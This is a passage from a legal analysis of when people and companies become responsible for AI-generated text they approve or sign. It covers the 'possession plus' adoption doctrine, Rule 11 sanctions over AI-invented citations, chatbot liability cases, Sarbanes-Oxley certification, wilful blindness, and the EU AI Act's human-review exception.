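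Transbay sued Chevron for overcharging. The $2.52 million appraisal was evidence against this claim, because it was $145,000 more than Tsachres had paid for the station. The trial judge at first allowed it, and Chevron's lawyers described it to the jury in their opening argument. Halfway through the trial, with the jury out of the room, Tsachres testified that he had never reviewed the appraisal before handing it over. He had said in an earlier deposition that he saw a copy before the purchase closed, but the judge did not think this showed he had read it, and excluded the appraisal. The jury awarded Transbay $495,000. If that was the amount of the overpayment, the jury thought the station was worth $1.88 million.

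The Ninth Circuit threw out the verdict and ordered a new trial. It held that a person who uses a document to accomplish something, or who acts in line with its contents, adopts the contents even if they never read them. It also doesn't matter whether the recipient relied on the document, so the chairman's lack of interest in the envelope did not help Tsachres. The court made an exception for someone who passes a document on as a "mere messenger". Tsachres claimed to be one, but the judges found this hard to believe because he had handed over the appraisal to get a loan he needed.

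### Possession plus

The court called its test "possession plus". Having a document is not enough to make its contents one's own, and the circumstances must also "tie the possessor and the document together in some meaningful way". Earlier cases show what this can mean:

- In *United States v. Ospina* (1984), a defendant in a drug case had two business cards with handwritten notes on the back, including an address. He adopted the notes by travelling to that address to pick up cocaine.
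- In *Sea-Land v. Lozen* (2002), an employee pasted a colleague's whole memo into her own email and added an incriminating remark based on it.
- In *Pilgrim v. Tufts* (1997), a university president received a grievance committee's report and followed its recommendation to take supervisory duties away from a boss accused of discrimination. He did so "without disclaimer".
- In *White Industries v. Cessna* (1985), a trial court described what it considered the most common situation, in which a party forwards a document because someone has asked for that sort of information.

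The Ninth Circuit acknowledged that the party in each of these cases had reviewed the document first, but the judges thought this made no difference. They drew a parallel with wilful blindness in criminal law, under which people can be guilty of submitting a false loan application that they deliberately avoided reading.

The difference seems more important than the court acknowledged. A man who travels to an address on a card shows that he believes the card. Tsachres showed at most that he expected the appraisal to help him, and he had some reason to doubt even that, because the bank that commissioned it had refused him a loan. But the rule covers statements that a party adopted *or* believed, so Chevron did not have to prove belief. Offering the appraisal to the bank to support his application was enough.

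Judge Piersol dissented. He conceded that if possession plus applied, the trial judge would have been wrong to keep the question from the jury, but he argued that the rule was new and should not apply to a trial already held. The trial judge had relied on earlier Ninth Circuit cases in which a party had to "hear, understand and accede to" a statement. The majority replied that those words came from a case about staying silent when someone else speaks, and that possession plus went back to *Ospina*.

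Piersol also objected to the parallel with wilful blindness. In a criminal case the jury decides whether the defendant was wilfully blind, but Piersol thought the new rule "swallows that issue" by treating use as adoption. He had a point, because the majority wrote that such use "constitutes an adoption" yet left the jury to decide whether Tsachres had adopted the valuation. It is not obvious what a juror could still weigh, apart from whether Tsachres was really just a messenger.

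### Applying the test to AI text

These cases suggest that a person can adopt a text either by using it to get something they want, as Tsachres did, or by doing what it recommends, as the university president did. A disclaimer is evidence against adoption. If Tsachres had told the bank that he disagreed with the valuation, Chevron would have struggled to present it as his. People wrote all of these documents, so applying the test to AI text is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because the test concerns what the party did with the document, not how it was produced.

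Suppose the burst-pipe letter also contains the sentence "Your policy was in force when the pipe burst", and the insurer later argues that the policy had lapsed. The customer offers the sentence as proof that it hadn't. Because the insurer used the letter to refuse her claim, it would be very unlikely to succeed in denying that it adopted the contents, even though the employee approved the letter unread. The customer might not need to show adoption, since Rule 801 separately covers statements by people a party has authorised to speak and by employees about their work.

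The false exclusion in the same letter raises no hearsay problem, because the customer wants to show that the insurer relied on the exclusion, not that the exclusion exists.

If the customer sued the employee personally, she could claim to be a mere messenger. Tsachres lost that argument because he had a "vested interest" in the appraisal and was not delivering information for someone else. The employee, by contrast, sends letters on the insurer's behalf and gains nothing from any particular refusal. The customer could reply that a messenger has no power to stop a letter, whereas the employee's job was to stop letters that were wrong. A court could go either way, so her click might make the text the company's statement but not her own.

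A forwarded summary is often an easier case. A regulator asks the insurer about the claim, and a manager replies with an AI summary of the plumber's report, according to which the pipe burst suddenly. If the insurer later argues that the pipe had been leaking for months, the customer can point out that the manager supplied the summary in answer to a request for that information, as in *White Industries*. A manager who forwards the summary to a colleague with the note "I haven't checked this, can you?" has probably not adopted its contents.

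Many companies now use software that writes up meetings and emails the notes to everyone who attended. Whether meeting notes become an attendee's own statement depends largely on what the attendee does after receiving them. Someone who never opens the email has possession without the "plus". The committee notes accept that silence can amount to adoption, but only where a person would be expected to protest if the statement were untrue. Failing to correct an automatic email is weak evidence of adoption. If the head of claims then carries out a decision recorded in the meeting notes, *Pilgrim* becomes the closer comparison.

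The Australian law firm Lander & Rogers warns in *AI generated notes as evidence* that such notes can attribute remarks to the wrong speaker and can look complete when they are not. It recommends marking them as drafts until someone has reviewed and approved them. The draft label is a useful disclaimer while it stays on, but a company that removes it without reading the notes gives up its best argument that the contents are not its own.

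Finally, suppose an AI agent displays the message "Close this file: the customer has withdrawn her claim", and a supervisor clicks "Approve". Closing the file is not a statement, because Rule 801 counts conduct as a statement only if the person intends it to assert something. But the displayed reason does assert something, and by clicking, the supervisor acted on it much as Ospina acted on the address on his card.

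The supervisor would have a better defence if the agent's reason were behind a link she never opened. Tsachres had not read the appraisal, but he knew that he was handing one over and what it was for. The Ninth Circuit wrote of a party who is "only vaguely aware" of a document's contents, and a supervisor who did not know a written reason existed is even less aware. An employer that wants approvals to count as adoption therefore has to show the signer what she is approving.

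### Text that nobody said

AI text may not be hearsay. Rule 801 defines the maker of a statement as "a person", and courts usually conclude that a machine's output is nobody's statement. Internet Cases' *Can generative AI turn hearsay into admissible evidence?* describes a 2025 Tennessee case, *Malia v. State Farm*, in which a company tried to exclude a report on wind conditions that its insurer wanted to use. A system had produced the report using storm models, radar data and AI. The court rejected the hearsay objection, citing a 2021 appeals court ruling on automatic logs of fax transmissions.

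A letter written by a language model is less like a fax log than this reasoning suggests. Internet Cases points out that the output may be only a rewritten version of a person's statement if that person supplied the factual claims in the prompt. An AI summary of a plumber's report still contains the plumber's assertions, which are hearsay if someone offers them to prove what happened to the pipe.

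*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives another reason why the hearsay rule probably does not fit AI output. The remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee, which proposes changes to the rules of evidence. The committee's main concern is whether the output is reliable.

If the hearsay rule rarely keeps AI text out, adoption matters more for deciding whose statement the text is than for getting it before a jury. When a program generates "your policy was in force," an insurer that hasn't adopted the text can tell the jury that such programs make things up. If the insurer has adopted it, the statement is the insurer's own, and the insurer has to explain why it told a customer something it now denies.

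Paragraph (d)(2)(B) covers adopting a *statement*, and if no person made one, there may be nothing to adopt. A court could avoid this problem by treating the text as the party's own statement from the moment the party used it. People already make statements in words they did not write, for example by signing a printed form.

Adoption may also let a party avoid the tests for reliability. Williams (2026), in *Rethinking Federal Rule of Evidence 707*, explains that courts now assess AI output under the rule for expert witnesses if it amounts to expert testimony, and otherwise under the rule for authenticating evidence. An AI estimate of house repair costs is close to an expert opinion. But if the insurer sent that estimate to a customer as the basis for its offer, she could present it as the insurer's adopted statement. According to the committee notes, admissions have long been free of the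 usual restrictions on opinions and second-hand knowledge.

The proposed Rule 707 would apply the standards for expert testimony to AI output that a party offers without an expert. Under a revised draft from May 2026, the party would ordinarily have to bring an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. The draft has no exception for output that the other side has adopted, so a court would have to decide whether Rule 707 or the rule on adopted statements prevails. But Rule 707 may never take effect. In May the committee put off another round of public comment and decided to hear from technical experts in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule was more than three years from taking effect at the earliest, and according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials are "inching toward mothballing"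 the project.

### What adoption does not prove

Adoption lets a jury hear a statement but does not make it true. At a new trial, Tsachres could still argue that the bank's appraiser had overvalued the station, and point to the two lower valuations of it as a working business. He could also repeat that he never opened the envelope, and the jury might well believe him.

Adoption also does not show that anyone was at fault. Chevron wanted the appraisal as evidence of the station's value, and it did not need to show that Tsachres had been careless or dishonest in passing it on. Similarly, the approval log helps the customer show that the insurer made the statements in her letter, but she would need other evidence to show that the employee or the manager had been careless.

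"I never read it" is therefore a poor argument for keeping a document out of court, but it can still persuade a jury. This leaves some room for plausible deniability, because a signer who cannot easily disown a statement can still deny knowing it was false.

### Acting on a chatbot's advice

Someone who follows a chatbot's advice may give their opponent useful evidence even if no question of adoption arises. *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (2026), in the Delaware Court of Chancery, involved the games company Krafton, which had bought the studio behind *Subnautica* for $500 million and owed up to $250 million more if the studio earned enough. The contract left the studio's founders and chief executive in control, and Krafton could fire them only for cause.

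By May 2025, Krafton's own forecasts pointed to an extra payment of about $192 million. A colleague warned Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, that the company would probably still owe the money even if it dismissed the studio's leaders for cause. Kim asked ChatGPT, and its answer was also that the payment would be difficult to cancel. ChatGPT later generated a strategy in case negotiations failed, which included taking control of the game's publishing rights on the online store Steam, winning over fans with messages about quality, and preparing materials for a legal defence.

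The court found that over the next month Krafton "followed most of ChatGPT's recommendations". It ruled that Krafton had breached the contract, and it reinstated the studio's chief executive and left damages for a later phase.

Krafton acted on the contents of a document, as the president did in *Pilgrim*. But a recommendation to lock someone out of Steam is neither true nor false, so a court can consider it without treating it as proof of any fact it asserts. The strategy was damaging because it matched what Krafton then did. According to Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog, the chat records were central to showing that the breach was deliberate and not a good-faith business judgment. Kim had also read the advice, so he had a much weaker claim to ignorance than Tsachres. He admitted at trial that he had deleted some of the relevant chats.

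### Companies bound without any sign-off

A company can be responsible for AI text that no employee has approved. One example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36 and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its actual policy did not allow applications after travel.

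Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

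A German court reached a similar result on 12 May 2026, in a case that DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares with *Moffatt*. A chatbot at the cosmetic treatment company Aesthetify falsely described the company's two managing directors, both doctors, as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. When a consumer association sued, the company replied that the chatbot worked autonomously and that no human had decided on its answers.

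The Higher Regional Court of Hamm nevertheless treated the answers as the company's own conduct and prohibited it from repeating the claims. The company had chosen to put the chatbot on its website and could influence its answers. After the complaint, the company had easily stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a keyword filter, which the judges took as evidence of that control. The ruling was not final as of June 2026, and the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

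DLA Piper suggests that courts may be moving towards holding companies "effectively" strictly liable for what their chatbots tell customers. That description fits the German ruling better than the Canadian one, which rested on a lack of reasonable care. It is also early to call this a trend, since DLA Piper knew of no similar American decision as of June 2026, though California has passed a law that stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

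If these rulings are a guide, the insurer would be responsible for the burst-pipe letter even if it abolished the approval step. Keeping the step might still help the insurer in a case like *Moffatt*, where a company can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care. But the insurer would need evidence that its employees had the time and information to find mistakes, and the approval log alone would not be enough.

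## Signatures that certify a check was made

A court deciding whether someone adopted a document looks at what they did with it, and in *Transbay* it did not matter that the owner had never read the appraisal. Some signatures commit the signer to more than the document's contents. An attestation is a signed declaration that something is true or that someone made a check, with legal consequences if it is false. Suppose the insurance employee's button read "I have compared this letter with the customer's policy" instead of "Approve". By clicking it, she would be stating what she had done, and the statement would be false if she had not opened the policy, even if the letter was right.

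A signer who certifies that she checked a policy for an exclusion can still honestly say she did not know it was missing, but she can hardly say she did not know whether she had looked. Many legal attestations are weaker because they cover only what the signer believed.

### What a lawyer certifies under Rule 11

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies to most papers that lawyers file in American federal civil cases. By signing or filing a paper, a lawyer certifies that, to the best of her knowledge and "after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. A judge who finds a violation can fine her or impose another sanction, but it must be no harsher than deterrence requires.

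Because the certification also refers to an inquiry, a lawyer who knew nothing cannot rely on the phrase "to the best of her knowledge" for protection. For AI-assisted briefs, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma (2026) states in its guidelines: "A reasonable inquiry requires human verification of cited authority."

In *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications* (1991), the Supreme Court settled how to judge the inquiry required before signing. A publisher of trade directories planted false entries in them to catch copyists, and accused a competitor of reproducing ten. The trial judge's law clerk spent an hour on the telephone and found nothing wrong with nine of the ten, so their presence in the competitor's directory did not show copying. The publisher had signed court papers itself, and the Supreme Court held it to an objective standard, based on what a reasonable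 person would have done before signing, so sincere belief in the accusation was no defence. The Court also wrote that a signature certifies that the signer "has read the document".

Two years earlier, in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the court had explained that the signing lawyer must make the inquiry himself. He "cannot leave it to some trusted subordinate, or to one of his partners", because his signature represents that he has personally applied his own judgment. This is a non-delegable duty, which stays with its holder even when someone or something else does the work. The court also concluded that only the signer, and not his firm, could be made to pay. A 1993 amendment reversed that part. The rule now makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations "absent exceptional circumstances", but the lawyer who signed remains responsible too.

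### Three signatures on eight invented cases

*Order on Sanctions and Other Disciplinary Action* (U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming, 2025) applied these rules to AI in *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a family's lawsuit over a fire. The family's lawyers filed a motion that cited nine cases, eight of which did not exist. One of the lawyers, Rudwin Ayala, had uploaded his draft of the motion to an AI tool belonging to his firm, Morgan & Morgan, with requests such as "add more case law regarding motions in limine" (motions to keep evidence from the jury), and had not checked any of the results.

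Ayala's supervisor, Michael Morgan, and the local lawyer, Taly Goody, had apparently never received a copy, but their electronic signatures were on it. Both had relied on Ayala's experience. Judge Kelly Rankin called that understandable but irrelevant to whether they had violated the rule. Some inquiry might have made it "a closer call", he said, but making none could not be reasonable. He compared them to people who are bound by a contract they signed without reading. He added that they could have spotted the fake citations without knowing that anyone had used AI, because none gave a page number and the dates were incomplete.

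Rankin fined Ayala $3,000 and removed him from the case, and fined Morgan and Goody $1,000 each. All three had admitted the mistake, withdrawn the motion and paid the other side's costs of answering it, which counted in their favour. In *Declaration of T. Michael Morgan in Response to Order to Show Cause*, Morgan (2025) called the risk of a court relying on invented cases "a nauseatingly frightening thought".

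### Five signatures and five degrees of fault

A year later, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas dealt with five signers of two briefs in a patent case, *Lexos v. Overstock* (*Memorandum and Order*, 2026). Sandeep Seth, a lawyer with more than thirty years of practice, had turned to ChatGPT while his mother and aunt were dying. In one prompt, he asked it to act as a judge and write an order ruling in his client's favour. ChatGPT supplied strong quotations that did not exist and cases that did not hold what it claimed. Judge Julie Robinson listed eleven such defects in one brief. After she struck them out, only three of its case citations remained.

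She found that all five lawyers had violated Rule 11 and admonished them publicly. The rest of the penalty depended on what each had done:

| Lawyer | Part in the two briefs | Further sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Sandeep Seth, co-counsel | Used ChatGPT, checked nothing and told no one | $5,000, removal from the case, a report to his state disciplinary authorities and a written checking procedure |
| Christopher Joe, lead lawyer and head of his firm | Read neither | $3,000 and a written checking procedure for the firm |
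| Kenneth Kula, senior counsel | Read neither, and was abroad on holiday when they were filed | $3,000 |
| David Cooper, local counsel | Read both but checked no citations, then filed them | $1,000 |
| Michael Doell, junior lawyer | Drafted other passages and made small edits to Seth's work | None |

Joe and Kula's violation was signing briefs they had not read. They argued that their firm banned AI and that they had no reason to suspect Seth of using it, but this was beside the point because a careful reader could have looked up the cases without knowing anything about ChatGPT. Robinson added that they could easily have avoided the risk because "they did not have to sign the documents."

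Reading the briefs seems to have saved Cooper $2,000, though Robinson also gave weight to his remorse. Cooper accepted that he had a duty to check, and had barred himself from serving as local counsel for outside lawyers for a year. Joe and Kula accepted no fault. Doell was not fined because his superiors had put him in an "untenable position" by telling him to tidy the work of a much more senior lawyer without giving him the authority to question it.

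Rule 11 therefore separates whether a lawyer violated the rule from what sanction the lawyer deserves, although the word "responsible" covers both. A lawyer violates the rule by signing without making the required inquiry, as both Doell and Seth did. Control, knowledge and pressure from superiors affect only the sanction. The rule makes everyone who signed answerable and then divides the blame, roughly as Kiener recommends, although a fine goes further than requiring an explanation.

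Robinson noted a gap in the objective standard. Some appeals courts require more to sanction a lawyer when the judge, rather than the other side, raises the violation. In the Second Circuit, which includes New York, the judge must then find bad faith if the lawyer can no longer withdraw the paper. A lawyer there who signed honestly but without checking might escape sanctions under Rule 11 because her opponent did not complain.

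### Relying on a subordinate's check

Unlike most of the signers in Kansas, Maren Bam had a checking procedure to point to. She owned a firm that handled Social Security appeals around the country, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona's *Order* (2025) describes the firm's usual procedure. A contract lawyer wrote the draft, a supervising staff lawyer spot-checked the citations, and Bam reviewed and signed the brief, "relying in good faith" on the other two. For the brief in question, her firm had also sent the contract lawyer a court's warning about AI and received an acknowledgement.

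Between five and seven of the brief's 19 citations were sound. Three cited cases did not exist, and the brief attributed them to real judges of the same court. The government's lawyers had not objected to any of this in their reply, so the judge found the problems herself. She concluded that the supervising lawyer had not followed the firm's review procedure and that Bam had not checked the citations either.

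Bam took responsibility for the brief but stressed that she had not knowingly submitted false citations. The judge summed up her defence as not knowing that anyone had misused AI, and answered that she "had a duty to know by reviewing the document". Although the inaccuracies were unintentional, she chose to sign without checking. Each person in Bam's chain could point to the one before, and none of the reviews caught three cases that a database search would have exposed.

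The judge removed Bam from the case, struck out the brief and notified the bar association in her home state, but did not fine her. Bam also had to write to the three judges whose names were on the fake cases, and send the order to every judge hearing any of her other cases. For a lawyer with a national practice, this was probably worse than a $1,000 fine. The same court later vacated part of the order on other grounds.

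In *Hill v. Workday*, the court also examined the responsibility of a supervisor who had not signed the filing. Katherine Cervantes, a lawyer at a small California firm, signed a filing with a citation that combined the name of one real case with the number of another. Judge Peter Kang sanctioned her in 2025, then turned to Lenden Webb, the firm's managing partner, whose name was printed in the signature block. Webb had neither drafted nor read the filing, and he first assumed that the court's demand for an explanation was not meant for him.

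Rule 11 did not apply, because it exempts disputes over the exchange of evidence before trial. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Response to Order to Show Cause* (2026) relied instead on the court's local rules, which incorporate California's professional duties for supervisors, and on its inherent power to discipline lawyers. Kang fined Webb $1,001 personally, barred his firm from paying it, and ordered four hours of training, half of it on supervision. The odd amount may be connected with a California law that requires lawyers to report many sanctions of $1,000 or more to the state bar. Kang remained uneasy that Webb had described plenty of training for his staff but no procedure for checking citations himself.

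Thomson Reuters, which sold the software, was not part of the proceeding. Webb told the court that a sales representative had said there was "no way" the tool could invent cases, though he had also read a disclaimer about errors. The Law Reporters' *US Judge Rules Senior Lawyers Liable for AI-related Errors by Junior Staff* (2026) quoted the company as denying that its tools had produced the citation and adding that responsibility "has always rested with the lawyer, and always will". If Webb remembered the sales pitch correctly, the company was promoting the tool as reliable while leaving the risk of error with the customer.

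### Firms and clients

Since 1993, firms have been supposed to share responsibility, but in practice a good policy can protect them. In Wyoming, Rankin did not pursue Morgan & Morgan because it had trained its staff not to use the AI tool as Ayala did. After the mistake, the firm had also added a notice that users "must independently verify" the output. His decision can be defended on the ground that a sanction would have achieved nothing more. But such a notice is easy to add, and it places the whole duty to verify on whoever clicks through it. Robinson was stricter in Kansas, where she considered a ban on AI worth little without training, enforcement or verification.

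Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* reports that policies and training did not prevent AI errors at one of Wall Street's most prestigious firms either. In April 2026, opposing lawyers found false citations in Sullivan & Cromwell's emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy case. A senior partner, Andrew Dietderich, confirmed in a letter to the judge that the errors included AI hallucinations, and apologised. The firm then re-reviewed everything else it had filed in the case, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026). The letter gave the court someone to question about the motion, but the firm's own checks had not caught the errors before filing.

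Judges elsewhere have divided the burden in quite different ways. In a California case reported by the ABA Journal, a retired judge whom the court had appointed as special master to help manage the case imposed $31,100 on two large firms jointly and spared their individual lawyers because the affair was "a collective debacle". An Oregon judge imposed no formal sanction on the firm Buchalter after one of its lawyers took the blame and the firm promised to educate the rest (ABA Journal's *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame*). The lawyer may well have deserved the blame, but a firm has an obvious interest in letting its junior staff take it.

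A client suffered the harshest outcome. Steven Feldman, a solo practitioner, filed false citations three times in a New York trademark case. Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* reports that the judge concluded he "has not, and apparently cannot, learn from his mistakes" and entered judgment against the company he was defending. The company had hired a licensed professional whose signature was supposed to protect it.

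### When the signer is a judge

Two federal judges issued rulings with similar errors in 2025. In New Jersey, Julien Neals withdrew a decision in a securities case after a lawyer pointed out invented quotations and misreported outcomes. In Mississippi, Henry Wingate replaced an order that had suspended a state law on diversity programmes. The original had quoted declarations from people who did not appear in the record.

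Senator Chuck Grassley asked both judges for an explanation, and they replied by letter in October. An intern for Neals had used ChatGPT for research, and one of Wingate's law clerks had used another AI program, Perplexity, to help with drafting. Each judge said his draft had gone out before its usual review. Neals adopted a written policy on AI. Wingate introduced a second independent review and had his staff print out the cases his drafts cited.

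Neither judge paid a fine. Rule 11 did not apply to them because it covers lawyers and people who represent themselves. Yet their explanation, that a subordinate used AI and the check did not happen, was much like the one that had not worked for Bam two months earlier. They could add that the drafts had gone out prematurely, whereas Bam chose to file hers. Even so, Wingate's order suspended a law, which no lawyer's brief can do by itself.

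Courts have been readier to enforce the personal duty behind a signature against lawyers than against judges. Goody paid $1,000 for a motion she had apparently never seen, while the public consequences for these two judges were a senator's questions and a promise to check more carefully. There are good reasons not to let one side in a lawsuit seek a fine against the judge. Judges need independence, appeals can correct their rulings, and other judges can investigate complaints of misconduct.

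### Whether the sanctions deter anyone

Robinson's order cites a database by the researcher Damien Charlotin, which had documented 509 cases involving AI-fabricated authorities by November 2025, before the Sullivan & Cromwell motion. The total includes filings by people without lawyers. A law review article from the same year found just over 40, which suggests how much such a count depends on who is looking and what they include.

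Some judges treat the rising number of cases as proof that fines do not work. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), an Alabama judge reasoned that if fines and public reprimands were effective, "there would not be so many cases to cite", and disqualified the lawyers instead. The judge wrote that one of them, a partner, apologized but also described "how very little work he personally puts in" to ensure that his team's motions were truthful. Rodriguez (2026), reviewing Rule 11 decisions on AI citations in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, likewise concludes that the sanctions are inconsistent and have failed to deter.

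A count of bad briefs alone cannot establish whether sanctions deter lawyers from filing them. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in a month and 1% contain an invented case. Two years later, they file 100,000 in a month and 0.3% contain one. The number of bad briefs has tripled from 100 to 300, although the rate has fallen by more than two-thirds. Detection has probably improved too, because judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for and each published sanction gives them another reason to check. To measure deterrence, a researcher would need the error rate among AI-assisted filings and a comparison between lawyers who faced strict sanctions and lawyers who did not.

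A better reason to doubt the fines is that a lawyer can still come out ahead by skipping the check. If checking a brief takes an hour that the lawyer could bill at $500, skipping it loses money on average only if a $1,000 fine follows more than half the time. Most unread briefs contain no fake cases, so the fine would follow less often than that. Any deterrent effect must come mainly from what accompanies the fine, such as embarrassment, a report to the bar or the loss of a client.

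### Certifying only what one knows

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and finance chief of a public company to sign for its accounts. Under section 302, they certify in every quarterly and annual report that they have reviewed it and that, "based on the officer's knowledge", it contains no materially false statement. Section 906 requires them to certify separately that the report fairly presents the company's finances. An officer who knowingly certifies this falsely faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to twenty years and $5 million if the false certification is also wilful.

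The prison sentences under section 906 are far heavier than any sanction under Rule 11, but they apply only to an officer who knew the report was inaccurate. An officer who signs an inaccurate report without reading it has falsely stated that they reviewed it. However, section 906 does not punish carelessness about the accounts, so knowing less can reduce an officer's risk of criminal liability.

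Section 302 also requires officers to certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, have designed them to bring important information to the officers' attention, and have recently evaluated them. An executive who claims that nobody told her about a fraud has therefore already vouched for the system that should have brought it to her attention. The same approach would suit AI. A finance chief cannot trace every figure in a report that an AI system helped prepare, but she can truthfully say whether anyone tested the system and what happened to the errors it made.

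Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the act. HealthSouth had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion over several years. Fifteen former executives pleaded guilty, including all five of its former finance chiefs, and several testified that Scrushy had directed the fraud. His defence was that they had committed it behind his back and were lying to shorten their sentences. In June 2005, an Alabama jury acquitted him on all 36 counts.

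The jurors had to acquit Scrushy if they had a reasonable doubt, so the verdict does not prove that he was ignorant, or even that they thought so. Most of the witnesses against him had deals to protect, and his signature proved only that he had certified the accounts, which nobody disputed. The prosecution still had to prove what he had known. In 2009, a state judge in a civil lawsuit by shareholders, where the burden of proof was lower, found that he had taken part in the fraud and ordered him to pay almost $2.9 billion.

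### Avoiding knowledge on purpose

The law has long recognised wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact one believes is probably true. Courts can treat it as equivalent to knowledge.

The Supreme Court gave its main modern definition of willful blindness in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). The French company SEB held an American patent on a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. A Hong Kong manufacturer, Pentalpha, bought one of SEB's fryers in Hong Kong, where it carried no American patent markings, and copied everything but the cosmetic features. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but didn't tell him it was a copy. He found no problem, and Pentalpha began selling the fryer to an American company.

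Pentalpha's lawyer may have searched conscientiously, but the company had made his sign-off worthless by withholding the one fact that would have shown him where to look. The court held Pentalpha liable for inducing patent infringement. It ruled that wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The court distinguished this from recklessness, which involves knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk, and from negligence, in which a person should have known of the risk but did not.

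Those requirements are hard to meet when an AI system is usually right. The insurance employee knows that only about one letter in 300 is wrong, so she does not believe there is a high probability of error in any particular letter, and not opening the policy does not make her wilfully blind. As the system improves, the doctrine becomes harder to apply to people who approve its output unread. The manager is more exposed to liability if she knows that the system invents exclusions in a certain type of policy and tells her staff not to investigate.

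The False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for payment from the federal government, sets a lower threshold. It defines "knowing" to include actual knowledge, "deliberate ignorance" and "reckless disregard" of whether the information is true, and requires no proof of intent to defraud. Violators owe triple damages plus a penalty for each claim. In *United States v. Krizek* (1997), a psychiatrist's wife prepared his bills largely by assuming that his sessions had been long, and on some days he seemed to have worked more than 24 hours. The federal appeals court in Washington held that his failure to review the bills was reckless disregard.

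Recklessness is more than an honest mistake. The Supreme Court held in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023) that whether a defendant acted knowingly under the False Claims Act depends on what it actually thought and believed. A clinic that tested its AI billing system, found it accurate and then missed an error would probably not be liable. One that submitted the system's bills for a year without testing any of them would be in a much worse position, especially if the totals were implausible.

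If these standards applied to the burst-pipe letter, the employee's best defence under an actual-knowledge rule would be that she had read nothing. Wilful blindness would hardly weaken that defence, given how reliable the system is. She might be liable for reckless disregard, and the case against the manager would be stronger, because the manager can see that one error in 300 means 220 wrong letters a year from this employee alone. Only the Rule 11 standard would rule out ignorance as a defence, because it requires a reasonable inquiry and she made none. If she did use her 90 seconds, she could reply that the circumstances allowed no further inquiry, and the insurer would then have to explain why it had asked her to certify a check that it gave her no time to make.

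## Laws that require or reward human review of AI output

Rule 11 is decades older than AI-written briefs, but newer laws deal directly with human review of AI output. Some require it. In California, for instance, a health insurer's software may not refuse care as medically unnecessary, so a health professional has to make that decision. Other laws reward review with an exemption. In the European Union, an organisation that uses AI to write about public affairs must label the text unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes responsibility for publishing it.

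A law that lifts a duty in exchange for human review rewards the cheapest review that qualifies. Suppose a website publishes 100 AI-written articles a day, and its owner thinks labelling them as AI-written would drive readers away. Spending half an hour checking the facts in each article would take 50 hours a day, or about seven editors. Skimming each article for two minutes would take one editor less than half a day. If skimming is enough to avoid the label, the owner has little reason to pay for more, apart from the fear of publishing something false. The law's effect therefore depends heavily on what it counts as review and whether anyone can tell afterwards that the review happened.

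### Review instead of a label

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It covers AI text "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest", such as a summary of a town council's decision, a report for investors or a storm warning. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the AI system, must disclose that AI generated or altered the text. Disclosure is not required if the text "has undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or company "holds editorial responsibility" for publishing it.

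In July 2026, the European Commission (2026) published guidelines that set a fairly high standard for this exception. Review means a "deliberate examination of the substance" by someone who knows the subject, and it must at least include checking the facts. Editorial control means an editor actually uses a power to approve, change or reject the text on its merits. Correcting the grammar, having another AI system check the text, or giving it "cursory editorial approval" does not count. If an editor approves an article and then asks a model to make it livelier, the exception no longer applies, and someone has to review the new version or label it.

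The Commission's AI transparency guidelines are not binding. The law firm William Fry expects them to shape what regulators look for, although the EU's Court of Justice has the final say (*Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published*, 2026). One of the Commission's examples is looser than its definition. An AI-generated safety warning qualifies if a public official approves it and the agency takes responsibility, but the example doesn't specify what the official has to check. The Commission presumably intended a real check, but an agency that wanted to do the minimum could rely on the example.

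The rules on recording reviews are weaker. Organisations can use the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) to show that they comply, and the Commission and the European AI Board have accepted it for that purpose, according to CADE Project's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements*. Media companies that sign the code can rely on their existing editorial procedures. Other signatories need a written policy that gives the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility and describes the staff and procedures they devote to review. But the code states that this "does not entail having to document individual instances of human review".

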